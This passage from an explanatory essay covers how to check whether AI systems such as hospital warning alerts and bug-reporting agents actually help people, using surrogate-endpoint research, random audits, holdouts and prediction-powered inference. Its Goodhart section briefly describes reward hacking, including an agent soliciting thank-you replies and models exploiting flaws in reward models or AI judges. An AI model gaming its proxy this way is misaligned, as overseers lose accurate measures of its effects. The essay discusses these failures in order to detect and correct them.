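Real accuracy figures are open to the same doubt. In a pilot of Epic's Deterioration Index, Caraballo found that about 18% of scores above 60 were correct. If staff were already preventing deterioration by acting on high scores, more of those patients were in danger than the 18% suggests. The same problem can distort comparisons between products. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores on records from seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, and NEWS, a simple score based on vital signs, predicted deterioration better than Epic's index. That ranking may well be fair, but if staff can see one score and not another, their response makes the visible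 one look worse.

This measurement error becomes a danger to patients when developers retrain the model on recent records, as they often do to keep up with changes in the hospital. A model trained on the records in the example will estimate the risk for such patients at 20%. If the hospital sends alerts only when the estimated risk is above 30%, these patients no longer trigger one. Staff aren't called, and the number who deteriorate returns to 40 in 100. The next update, trained on that higher rate, restores the alert, so the patients' safety depends on which version is running.

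### Predictions that come true because staff believe them

A prediction can also lead staff to withhold care, and a harmful model then looks accurate in the records. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients it could have helped.

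Some invented numbers show what this does to the records. There are 100 patients with each kind of tumour:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Fast tumours, alive after six months | 40 | 20 |
| Slow tumours, alive after six months | 60 | 60 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The *AUC* is a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the chance that the model predicts longer survival for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, but the AUC goes up because the patients who were already likely to die now die more often. If the hospital retrains the model, the model will predict 20% survival for fast tumours instead of 40%, which makes treating them seem even more pointless.

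Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases exist in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Their simulations produced harmful cases even when the treatment helped patients on average. These results show that the problem doesn't require unusual circumstances, but they don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

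They also prove a result about *calibration*, the match between predicted risks and what happens. If a model is well calibrated, 40 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. If a model is well calibrated on the old records and stays so after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has made no difference to patients. Either treatments did not change, or they changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect.

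A loss of calibration is therefore a sign that something has changed, but it doesn't show whether patients are better off. In the earlier examples, the alert predicted 40 deteriorations and the radiotherapy model predicted 40 survivors, and the records showed 20 of each. Fewer patients than predicted deteriorated in the first case, but fewer survived in the second. To tell such cases apart, a hospital has to know how staff responded to the predictions. A change in the kind of patients it admits could also produce either pattern. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European drug regulators for guidance that centres on monitoring predictive performance. A hospital that monitored only predictive performance might keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw the alert.

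The same thing could happen in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, published in 2025, considers a model used to ration machines that add oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model rules out patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If it puts people who have had a stem-cell transplant in that group, they stop getting the treatment and more of them die. The machines may improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital would not find out because it no longer uses the machines to treat them.

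Even a correct prediction can block learning in this way. Suppose staff withdraw treatment from a man because he is predicted to die, and he would have died even with treatment. His record looks exactly like that of a man who died after the same decision but whom treatment would have saved. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* therefore counts both predictions as self-fulfilling, although only the second changed whether the patient lived.

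### Too many alerts

Although feedback can make a good alert look bad, some alerts are bad. The best-known example is Epic's sepsis model, a separate product from the Deterioration Index. Hundreds of hospitals had the model when outside researchers tested it in 2021. Liu and colleagues report that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while producing alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. If 5 in 100 patients develop sepsis, roughly the rate in the CONCERN trial, the model would produce alerts for 18 of the 100, and only one or two of those 18 would have sepsis.

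Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results like these could be partly due to staff preventing the outcome. The sepsis model would still perform poorly after allowing for this. It caught 33 of every 100 recorded cases, and even if staff had prevented another 33 by acting on its alerts, it would have caught 66 of 133 and missed about half.

The evidence for newer sepsis systems is better, but its quality varies. Liu and colleagues cite one system that led to more treatment and another for which a before-and-after comparison suggests fewer deaths. *An artificial intelligence (AI) tool achieved high diagnostic accuracy* (Xi, September 2026) summarises a study of a tool that looks for sepsis in adults who arrive with a suspected infection. As the title suggests, the study mainly measured the tool's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether patients do better when doctors use it.

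Frequent false alarms waste clinicians' time and can delay help for a patient whose alert is correct. *MEWS++*, a 2020 paper on a model that predicts patient deterioration, cites evidence that clinicians respond more slowly as the number of alarms needing no action grows. This is called *alert overload*, or alarm fatigue. Duke University's health innovation institute, DIHI, reports that an earlier warning score at Duke caused alarm fatigue without reducing deaths or transfers to intensive care.

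The feedback problem makes overload worse. Of the 100 patients the good alert flagged, 80 did not deteriorate. To a busy nurse, all 80 look like false alarms, although staff prevented an emergency in 20 of those cases. Staff who judge an alert by what they see afterwards may stop trusting one that works.

Hospitals can check whether alerts are overloading staff by tracking how many they respond to and how quickly. A falling response rate is a warning sign, but a rising one does not mean that patients are better off. At RWJBarnabas, the software sends no alert if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours. These rules are sensible, but they would raise the response rate even if staff behaved the same way, because they remove alerts that staff would have ignored. A hospital could also raise the rate by moving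 its alert threshold from 60 to 70. Staff would respond to a larger share of alerts but get no warning about patients with scores in the sixties.

### Keeping the records usable

After each alert, hospitals can record who responded, how soon, and what they did. Without this record, nobody can tell whether a flagged patient stayed well because she was never in danger or because a doctor gave her antibiotics within the hour. The record alone is not enough to settle the question, because staff go first to the patients who worry them most.

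*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 paper, proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that an earlier prediction influenced. This would weaken the feedback loop but leave less data to learn from, and it could introduce a new distortion. If staff respond to nearly every patient who looks ill, the outcomes with full weight come mostly from patients who looked well, and a model would again learn to associate a high score with fairly low risk.

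A hospital can test more directly whether alerts help patients by making some of them silent, so that staff don't see them. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a non-randomised study of 2,740 patients on four wards at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, some of which had silent alerts. Patients whose staff got alerts were 43% more likely to have their care stepped up, and less likely to die within 30 days, than patients on the wards with silent alerts. The wards may have differed in other ways, and the pandemic ended the study early.

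A hospital could avoid the difference between wards by silencing a small random share of its alerts. Suppose the good alert flags 2,000 patients a year and the hospital silences it for 200 of them. About 40% of the 200 would deteriorate (95% range 33% to 47%), compared with about 20% of the other 1,800 (18% to 22%). One year of data would be enough to show clearly that the alert is accurate and that the response works. But staff could have prevented about 40 of the deteriorations among the 200, so a hospital should do this only while it is unsure whether the alert helps, and stop as soon as it knows. Gallo and colleagues suggest a gentler option, changing the threshold from time to time and repeating their analysis at each one. That would show how much alerts help at different levels of risk, and patients with very high scores could all still get alerts.

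Another approach is to estimate what would have happened without prompt treatment. An analyst finds patients who did not get it and gives them extra weight, so that they also represent similar patients who did. If 80% of patients with certain readings got treatment and 20% did not, each untreated patient counts five times. The weights can account only for differences that were recorded. A doctor may have left a patient untreated because the patient looked comfortable, and if nobody wrote that down, the analyst will underestimate the danger the treated patients would have faced without treatment. If every patient with those readings got treatment, there are no untreated patients to base the estimate on.

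*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports a study that used weights of this kind and covered more than two million hospital visits in Denmark. The study compared the NEWS score with a machine-learning model that also used blood results and medical history. Overall, the model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS. Among patients whose NEWS score was already high, it identified 78 more per 10,000. Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for high-risk patients, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict deaths. Despite the article's title, the study did not measure whether the predictions helped anyone, and Yesil agrees that only trials can confirm that closer monitoring improves survival.

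Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose that models estimate how much a treatment would improve each patient's chances, instead of who is likely to die. In the radiotherapy example, the patients with fast-growing tumours would then have received the treatment. But such a model needs reliable evidence of how different patients respond, and a hospital that has always given the treatment to the same kind of patient has little of that evidence in its records.

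Mount Sinai avoids training on altered outcomes by using doctors' judgements. Intensive care physicians visit the 15 patients with the highest scores each day, and the hospital retrains its model on their assessments. A doctor can record that a patient was in danger even if treatment then saved her, so the model does not learn that she was safe. But the physicians visit these patients because the model ranked them highly, so they may be inclined to agree with it. The visits also miss patients whom the model wrongly ranks as safe, so they can't correct its most dangerous mistakes.

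## When a proxy can be trusted and how a developer could check it

Medical trials that wait for patients to relapse or die can take ten years or more. To get answers sooner, researchers often measure a proxy that changes earlier, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which they call a *surrogate endpoint*. Some surrogates have worked well and many have not, and the same reasons apply to proxies such as accepted bug reports and answered alerts.

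### Prentice's conditions

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measure deserves the name "surrogate", he argued, only if testing a treatment's effect on it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this standard into four conditions. Applied to an AI's action, they are:

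1. The action changes the outcome.
2. The action changes the proxy.
3. The outcome depends on the proxy.
4. Among people with the same value of the proxy, it makes no difference to the outcome whether the AI acted.

The fourth condition means that the action affects the outcome only through the proxy. Reporting the Ghost flaw fails this condition if the proxy is whether a site installed the fix, because the report also put sites still running the old version in more danger, and a count of installed fixes would not include that harm.

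To check the fourth condition, a developer needs outcomes for people the AI acted on and for similar people it left alone, and a developer with only a proxy has neither. A proxy can also meet the conditions for one kind of action and fail them for another, so passing a check on hospital alerts is little evidence that it works for emails. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". The criteria are still a good guide to what can go wrong.

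### Heart drugs that improved the proxy and killed patients

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors in the 1980s had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed likely that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Of its 2,309 recruits, 1,727 qualified because a drug had suppressed their extra beats, and the trial randomly assigned each of them to continue on the drug or get a placebo.

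After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). That is about 34 more deaths than there would have been at the placebo group's rate. The researchers stopped this part of the trial.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs as an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the proxy, a better proxy goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still does harm. Invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 patients show how this can happen:

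| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Few extra beats | 400 patients, 8 die (2%) | 900 patients, 54 die (6%) |
| Frequent extra beats | 600 patients, 30 die (5%) | 100 patients, 9 die (9%) |
| All patients | 38 die | 63 die |

In both columns, patients with few extra beats are less likely to die, and the drug moves 500 patients into that group. A researcher who assumed that the death rate in each row would stay the same would predict 23 deaths with the drug, or 15 lives saved. But the drug also harms the heart in a way that the count of extra beats does not capture, which raises the death rate in each row by four percentage points. As a result, 25 more patients die with the drug than without it.

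Hospital records could easily have hidden the drugs' harm, which only comparison with a placebo group revealed. A later analysis of CAST and its successor found about 40% fewer deaths from abnormal rhythms among patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress than among those whose beats were hard to suppress. Anyone comparing just these two groups might have concluded that suppression saved lives. Patients whose beats were easy to suppress were less likely to have had heart failure or an earlier heart attack, but their risk was still lower after adjustment for such differences.

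*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions, from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, for judging whether a proxy could mislead in this way. Each has a counterpart for an AI that sends warnings:

- **Could the action do harm that bypasses the proxy?** A doctor who answers an alert may neglect another patient.
- **Could something else cause both a good proxy and a good outcome?** Well-staffed wards answer more alerts and also lose fewer patients, whatever the alerts are worth.
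- **Could the action change the proxy for people other than those whose outcome depends on it?** Careful owners might patch their sites a week early because of a warning, although their usual update would have come in time. Owners who needed the warning might ignore it.

These questions call for judgement, but a developer can answer them before collecting any outcome data. If the answer to any of them is "quite possibly", the developer should not rely on the proxy alone.

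### Tracking people and tracking effects

Cancer researchers have found a more practical test than Prentice's. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) distinguish two claims that people often confuse: that a surrogate predicts which patients do well, and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on survival. Testing the second claim requires several randomised trials. Researchers estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome in each trial, then measure how closely the two are related across trials with *R²*, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one).

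Some breast cancer patients have no detectable cancer left when surgeons operate after drug treatment. At any given time, these patients had a 56% lower risk of relapse, death or a similar event than the others. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the *R²* between a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no detectable cancer and its effect on later events was 0.03. Doctors could use the absence of detectable cancer to judge a patient's prospects, but it was almost useless for deciding which treatment was better.

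Other surrogates are better predictors. In eight trials of a different group of breast cancer treatments, the *R²* between effects on relapse-free survival and effects on overall survival was 0.85, after the researchers left out one trial that did not fit. Using that surrogate could cut the time before a trial has enough events to analyse from about 13 years to 6.

A proxy can also stop working. In advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before a tumour grew once predicted its effect on survival very well, with an *R²* of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an *R²* of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that doctors by then had more treatments to offer after a tumour had grown, so delaying its growth had less effect on survival. A software proxy could fail in a similar way. Installing a fix within a month protects most sites if attackers usually take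 three months to use a flaw, but far fewer if attackers with AI tools need only days.

No developer seems to have enough trials for this kind of analysis of AI alerts. The five alert trials described earlier used different proxies and outcomes, so they do not provide comparable pairs of proxy and outcome results. A company that sells one alert to fifty hospitals could produce such pairs by randomising the alert at each hospital and recording responses and deaths.

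### When the proxy measures the wrong thing

Some proxies fail because they accurately measure something other than what people need. American health systems use software to pick patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program that predicted the cost of each patient's care. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

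The program used cost as a stand-in for illness, but cost also depends on whether a patient can get care. Suppose two women are equally ill. One sees specialists, and her care costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments, and her care costs $6,000. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second woman as healthier and may deny her help, even though she needs it more.

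Checking such a program's predictions against the bills would not reveal the problem, and training it on more bills would not fix it. A developer has to compare the score with a separate measure of need, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with signs of uncontrolled illness. The developer should also compare results across groups, because the average can be good even when one group is served badly. An agent that judged its emails by the replies would have the same fault, since it would learn to help people who have time to write back.

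### When outcomes are missing for some cases

A developer may measure the right outcome but see it only for some people. Statisticians call outcomes recorded this way *selective labels*. Liu and colleagues use the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would have missed the trial only if the judge released him. Records of released defendants are therefore a poor basis for predictions about all defendants. Appeals against removed posts have the same gap, since only some removals are appealed.

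In medicine, the problem arises when doctors test only patients who already look ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns software that reads heart tracings, traces the idea to 1983 work on "verification bias". Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a blocked artery. Doctors test the patients who worry them most and find 60 of the 100. A program had flagged 54 of those 60, so it appears to catch 90% of cases. But because it relied on much the same signs as the doctors, it flagged only 10 of the other 40, whom nobody tested, so it actually caught 64% of cases.

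Retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a system that accepts or rejects people and is retrained on outcomes recorded only for those it accepts. In the paper's simplest example, everyone the system accepts turns out well. Each round of training then increases the system's confidence in its rule, up to the maximum the model allows, regardless of what would have happened to the people it rejected.

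To fix this, someone has to look at cases that would normally go unseen. If the test is safe, a hospital could offer it to a small random sample of the patients whom doctors would have sent home. A developer of a warning system could check a random sample of the cases in which the system gave no warning. Otherwise the developer will learn about false alarms but not about the people the system failed to warn.

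### When developers train a system on the proxy

A proxy that works well today may stop working once someone rewards high scores on it. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both explain these four ways.

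**Regressional.** The proxy is the true value plus some error, so the highest scores tend to reflect luck as well as quality. Suppose bug reports have an average usefulness of 50 points, and error and real differences in usefulness contribute equally to the variance in a grader's scores. If both follow a bell curve, the expected usefulness of a report that scores 90 is only 50 + ½ × (90 − 50) = 70. Choosing the top reports still helps, though less than the scores suggest. A developer who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

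In the **extremal** case, the proxy tracks the outcome over the usual range but not far outside it. Among ordinary bug reports, more detailed ones may be more useful. But an agent rewarded for detail might write a forty-page report that no maintainer has time to read. This is harder to anticipate because the earlier data doesn't show where the relation breaks down.

In a **causal** failure, the proxy and outcome are correlated because something else causes both, so raising the proxy does nothing for the outcome. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. Training a model to write longer answers does not make them more informative. Forcing doctors to click on an alert may likewise raise the response rate without improving the outcome.

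In an **adversarial** failure, someone who benefits from a good score manipulates it. An agent that scores a point for each grateful reply could ask recipients to thank it, or write only to people known for answering politely. The 2022 paper says its experiments probably did not capture this kind of failure because the models were too weak to plan such strategies. It warns against applying its results to stronger models, and models have become far more capable since then.

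*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the failure usually develops during training. Early on, higher-scoring responses really are better. As training continues, the model moves towards kinds of response that were rare in the data used to build the scorer. The scorer is unreliable on these, and superficial signs of quality start to dominate its scores. A check made before training can miss this, so a developer needs to check the proxy against new outcomes after each major round of training.

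AI graders need particular care because developers increasingly use one model to judge another's work. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures how often such a judge passes an agent that failed its task. It treats this "false-pass rate" as a measure of how far the judge has come to reward form over results. It can calculate the rate because its test environments record whether the agent succeeded. When an agent writes to a stranger, the developer has no such record unless someone finds out what happened.

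### Correcting a proxy with a random sample

A developer doesn't have to choose between a cheap measure of everything and an expensive measure of a little. It can follow up a random sample of actions to their outcomes, see how far the proxy is off, and apply the correction to all of them:

**Corrected mean = mean proxy over all cases + mean of (outcome − proxy) in the sample**

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose an agent has sent 10,000 bug reports, and a second model grades 90% of them as useful. The developer picks 200 at random and finds out what happened to each. The grader had also rated 90% of these 200 as useful, but only 55% were. The grader's figure was 35 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 reports is 90 − 35 = 55%.

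The correction removes most of the grader's upward bias but hardly makes the estimate more precise. With the 200 reports alone, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 48% to 62%. How much the other 9,800 grades narrow that range depends on how closely grades correlate with outcomes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb that good predictions reduce the number of follow-ups needed by a fraction of roughly *R²*, here the squared correlation between grade and outcome.

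In this example, *R²* can't be higher than 0.136. Even if the grader never missed a useful report, 3,500 useless reports would get the same grade as the 5,500 useful ones. The grade would show for certain whether a report was useful only for the 1,000 graded as useless. In that best case, the standard error falls to 3.3 points.

The formula can even make the estimate worse. If the grades have nothing to do with usefulness, chance differences between the grades in the sample and the grades overall just add noise. A refined version multiplies the grades by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen according to how informative they are. For the best case above, the weight is about 0.6. The table shows what different graders are worth to a developer who follows up 200 reports, 55% of which are useful:

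| Grader | Standard error | Follow-ups needed for the same precision without a grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Grades 90% useful, misses no useful report, weighted | 3.3 points | About 230 |
| Grades 90% useful, unrelated to usefulness, unweighted | 4.1 points | About 145 |
| Correct for 95% of useful and 95% of useless reports, weighted | 1.6 points | About 960 |

An accurate grader is therefore very valuable, while an overgenerous one adds the equivalent of about 30 follow-ups. The developer can't tell which kind it has until it follows up on some cases.

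The developer also has to estimate the best weight from the sample, which reduces precision somewhat. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rough rule that the grades are still worth using if their correlation with outcomes is above 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), where *n* is the number of follow-ups. The threshold is 0.10 for 200 follow-ups and 0.35 for 20. The best-case grader in the example has a correlation of 0.37, so it would be barely worth using with 20 follow-ups.

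*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method works only if the predictions come from a model that wasn't trained on the same follow-up data. If the developer adjusts the grader until it agrees with the 200 outcomes, the grader will look more accurate than it is and the range will be too narrow. The developer should use one sample to improve the grader and a fresh one to correct its estimates.

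The sample must also come from the same set of actions as the grades it corrects. Results from curl's well-tested code can't correct the grades for reports to small projects with one maintainer. Asking several AI models to grade each report doesn't replace follow-up. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, cite a comparison of 349 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Better models tended to make more similar errors, so agreement among three leading models could easily be a shared mistake.

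Missing answers can undo the benefit of random selection. If only 120 of the 200 recipients respond and 66 of them found the report useful, the share among respondents is still 55%, but the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 33% to 73%, depending on the other 80. It would be better to choose 100 recipients and work hard to learn about all of them.

### Reaching strangers and auditing at random

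A developer can follow up on an action only if it knows the action happened. Each email, web form or bug report an agent sends could carry a random code and an address for replies. The developer's log would link the code to the transcript, the model version and whoever was running the agent. A recipient could enter the code on the developer's website to confirm that the message was genuine, then report what came of it or ask for a correction.

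This would give recipients a way to contest an agent's actions, which they lacked in the earlier incidents. The address should belong to the company, since the agent may no longer be running by the time someone replies. The software that sends the message should add the code automatically, because the agent might leave it out.

Most recipients won't write, so the developer also needs to audit a random sample of all actions, as described for removed posts. It can check risky actions at a higher rate, as long as it adjusts the estimate for this. Suppose an agent took 9,500 routine actions and 500 that could seriously affect someone. Auditors check 100 of each and find 2 harmful routine actions and 20 harmful risky ones. Each audited routine action represents 95 actions, and each risky one represents 5, so the estimated total is 2 × 95 + 20 × 5 = 290 harmful actions, or 2.9%. Without the adjustment,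 the estimate would be 11%.

Audits are weak at finding rare harms. If auditors check 200 of 10,000 actions and find no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 of the 10,000. A developer therefore does best to use complaints to find rare disasters and audits to measure ordinary failures.

### Staggered rollouts and holdouts

An audit can show that 55% of warnings led to a useful result, but it can't show what would have happened without them. To find that out, a developer needs a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that doesn't get the AI's help for a time. The silent alerts in hospital trials are one example.

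A *staggered rollout* is easier to accept because everyone gets the help eventually. A company with 400 hospitals to connect could randomly assign 100 to start in each of four months. In the second month, it compares deaths at the 200 hospitals that have the alert with deaths at the 200 still waiting. A wave of flu that month should affect both groups equally, but it could distort a comparison of each hospital with its own past. The method works only if the benefit shows up before the last group starts.

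Anthropic has far more candidate software flaws than it can review and report, so some people already have to wait. Among findings of similar severity, it could randomly choose which to handle first and later compare what happened to the two groups. This would not reduce the number of reports sent, and no group would wait longer on average than under an arbitrary order.

Even so, the comparison might include too few flaws to show an effect on attacks. About 1.3% of AI-found flaws in Garrity's count were known to have been exploited. If faster reporting halved that rate, a study would need about 3,600 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 7,200, is more than the 5,087 Anthropic had reported by November. The developer would have to pool several years of data or work with other companies. It could also measure how soon users installed the fixes,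 but that is a proxy and has the weakness that the Ghost case exposed.

If two flaws are in the same library, reporting one may lead the maintainers to find the other. A developer can keep this spillover from biasing the comparison by assigning whole projects, rather than individual flaws, to early or late reporting, but this leaves fewer independent units to compare.

### Training a system on what happened to people

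Once a developer has recorded outcomes, it can use them to limit what the next version of the system does. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, present a training method called THEIA that does this for classifiers. The user sets a limit on some measured effect on people, and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, such as 10%. THEIA then works as follows:

1. It takes records from an earlier classifier that made its decisions partly at random, with known probabilities. Each record includes what later happened to the person.
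2. It splits the records in two and uses one part to find an accurate new classifier that seems likely to stay within the limit.
3. It uses the other part to estimate what would happen to people under the new classifier. If the old one warned a certain kind of person 20% of the time and the new one would do so 60% of the time, each past warning counts three times. Each case without a warning counts half, because the chance of no warning falls from 80% to 40%.
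4. It calculates a cautious upper estimate of the harm. If that exceeds the limit, it returns "No Solution Found" instead of a classifier.

Weber and colleagues tested the method on data about young people leaving foster care and about 250,000 loan applicants. The classifiers THEIA returned always stayed within the limits, while several standard fairness methods regularly broke at least one. With little data, THEIA was slightly less accurate than the other methods, at about 90% in the foster-care test, but it caught up as the data grew.

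These tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, not that it helped anyone. In the foster-care test, the researchers generated the effects on people with a formula that combined the classifier's prediction with random variation. The guarantee also covers only the measured effect. If a company entered "alerts answered" as the effect, the system would reliably produce answered alerts, whether or not they helped anyone.

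Few developers have the records THEIA needs. If the earlier system never warned some group of people, a developer can't learn from its records what a warning would do for them. Random audits and holdouts would supply both the outcomes and the randomness THEIA needs, so a developer that runs them for evaluation could also use the data for training.

### Is it right to withhold a warning?

One objection to holdouts is that they leave people without help. If an agent finds a flaw that lets anyone take over a hospital's servers, the agent's developer should report it immediately, and no research interest could justify a delay. The same applies to any warning that clearly prevents serious harm with little downside.

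Most actions are less clear-cut. Before CAST, a doctor who withheld the heart drugs from half her patients would have made those patients more likely to live, though she might have seemed reckless. The trial made withholding fair by choosing at random who got the drugs, and it stopped once the harm was clear. The case for a holdout is strongest when informed people disagree about whether the action helps, when a delay does little damage, or when there isn't enough help for everyone anyway. Unrequested thank-you emails easily meet the first two conditions.

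Consent is a harder problem, because people who never chose to deal with an AI have not agreed to take part in a study of it. The kidney-alert trial showed that an ethics board that waives consent can misjudge the risk. But a developer that sends warnings to everyone without a comparison group is also experimenting on people, and it learns less. An outside ethics board, a published plan and a rule for stopping early would give third parties some protection whether or not there is a comparison group.

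Follow-up also takes people's time. If each enquiry takes ten minutes, asking 200 recipients takes about 33 hours of their time in total, while asking all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700. Sampling also saves the developer money. A developer can often learn the outcome without asking anyone, for example by checking whether a project has released a fix. Where it has to ask, it could pay people, keep to one or two questions, and never write again to anyone who declines. It should count those who decline as unknown, since leaving them out would bias the results towards people who liked the message.

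Privacy may be the most serious objection to tracking outcomes. To find out whether a patient died or a site was broken into, the developer would have to keep records about people who never dealt with it. Keeping such records on thousands of strangers could do more harm than a few bad emails.

Developers can avoid much of this tracking. To compare two randomised groups, a developer needs only the number of patients and deaths in each, which the hospital can send without names. Correcting a proxy requires matching each grade with its outcome, but the developer can send its grades to the hospital, which can do the matching. Totals can still reveal something about individuals if the groups are very small. For an email to a private person, no institution may hold the records, in which case a voluntary reply may be all the developer should seek.

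### What developers publish and what the rules require

AI companies publish little of this. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside evaluators. They scored the detail on seven topics, such as bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

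Part of the gap probably arises because the researchers searched for outside work by topic, whereas a developer's report scores zero on any topic it omits. The decline over time is harder to explain this way. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one in the study. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

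None of the seven topics covers what eventually happened to people. Reuel and colleagues left out effects that depend on how someone uses a model, because developers often lack the knowledge to assess them. This is reasonable for a study of general-purpose models, but it means that even the fullest report in the sample would not show whether third parties were better off.

Academic measures have a similar focus. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 articles, nearly all published before September 2023. About 57% assessed the model itself and 43% its output, with some overlap, and many had little connection to where people experience harm. Outside reviewers might fill this gap. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) tested a process for examining both how an organisation builds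 a system and what the system produces. The test covered only two systems and did not attempt to show that better processes cause better outcomes.

The law now requires more monitoring, mainly of harm. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025. These include death or serious harm to anyone's health, whether or not they used the system. The Act also requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as some medical software, to collect performance data throughout a system's life. Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. An agent that emails software maintainers would probably not count as high-risk.

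The United States has no general federal law of this kind. The risk-management framework from its standards agency, NIST, is voluntary, and Kim and colleagues describe it as mainly for an organisation's internal use. Makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, but this rule covers AI software only if it counts as a device. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that injures someone but would not include a false tip that ends up in a police spam folder.

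These rules could reveal serious failures sooner, but a company can comply with all of them without knowing whether its system helps anyone. Incident reports depend on somebody noticing the harm and linking it to the AI. The rules generally don't require a developer to follow up with a random sample of the people its system affected, or to compare them with similar people it didn't affect.
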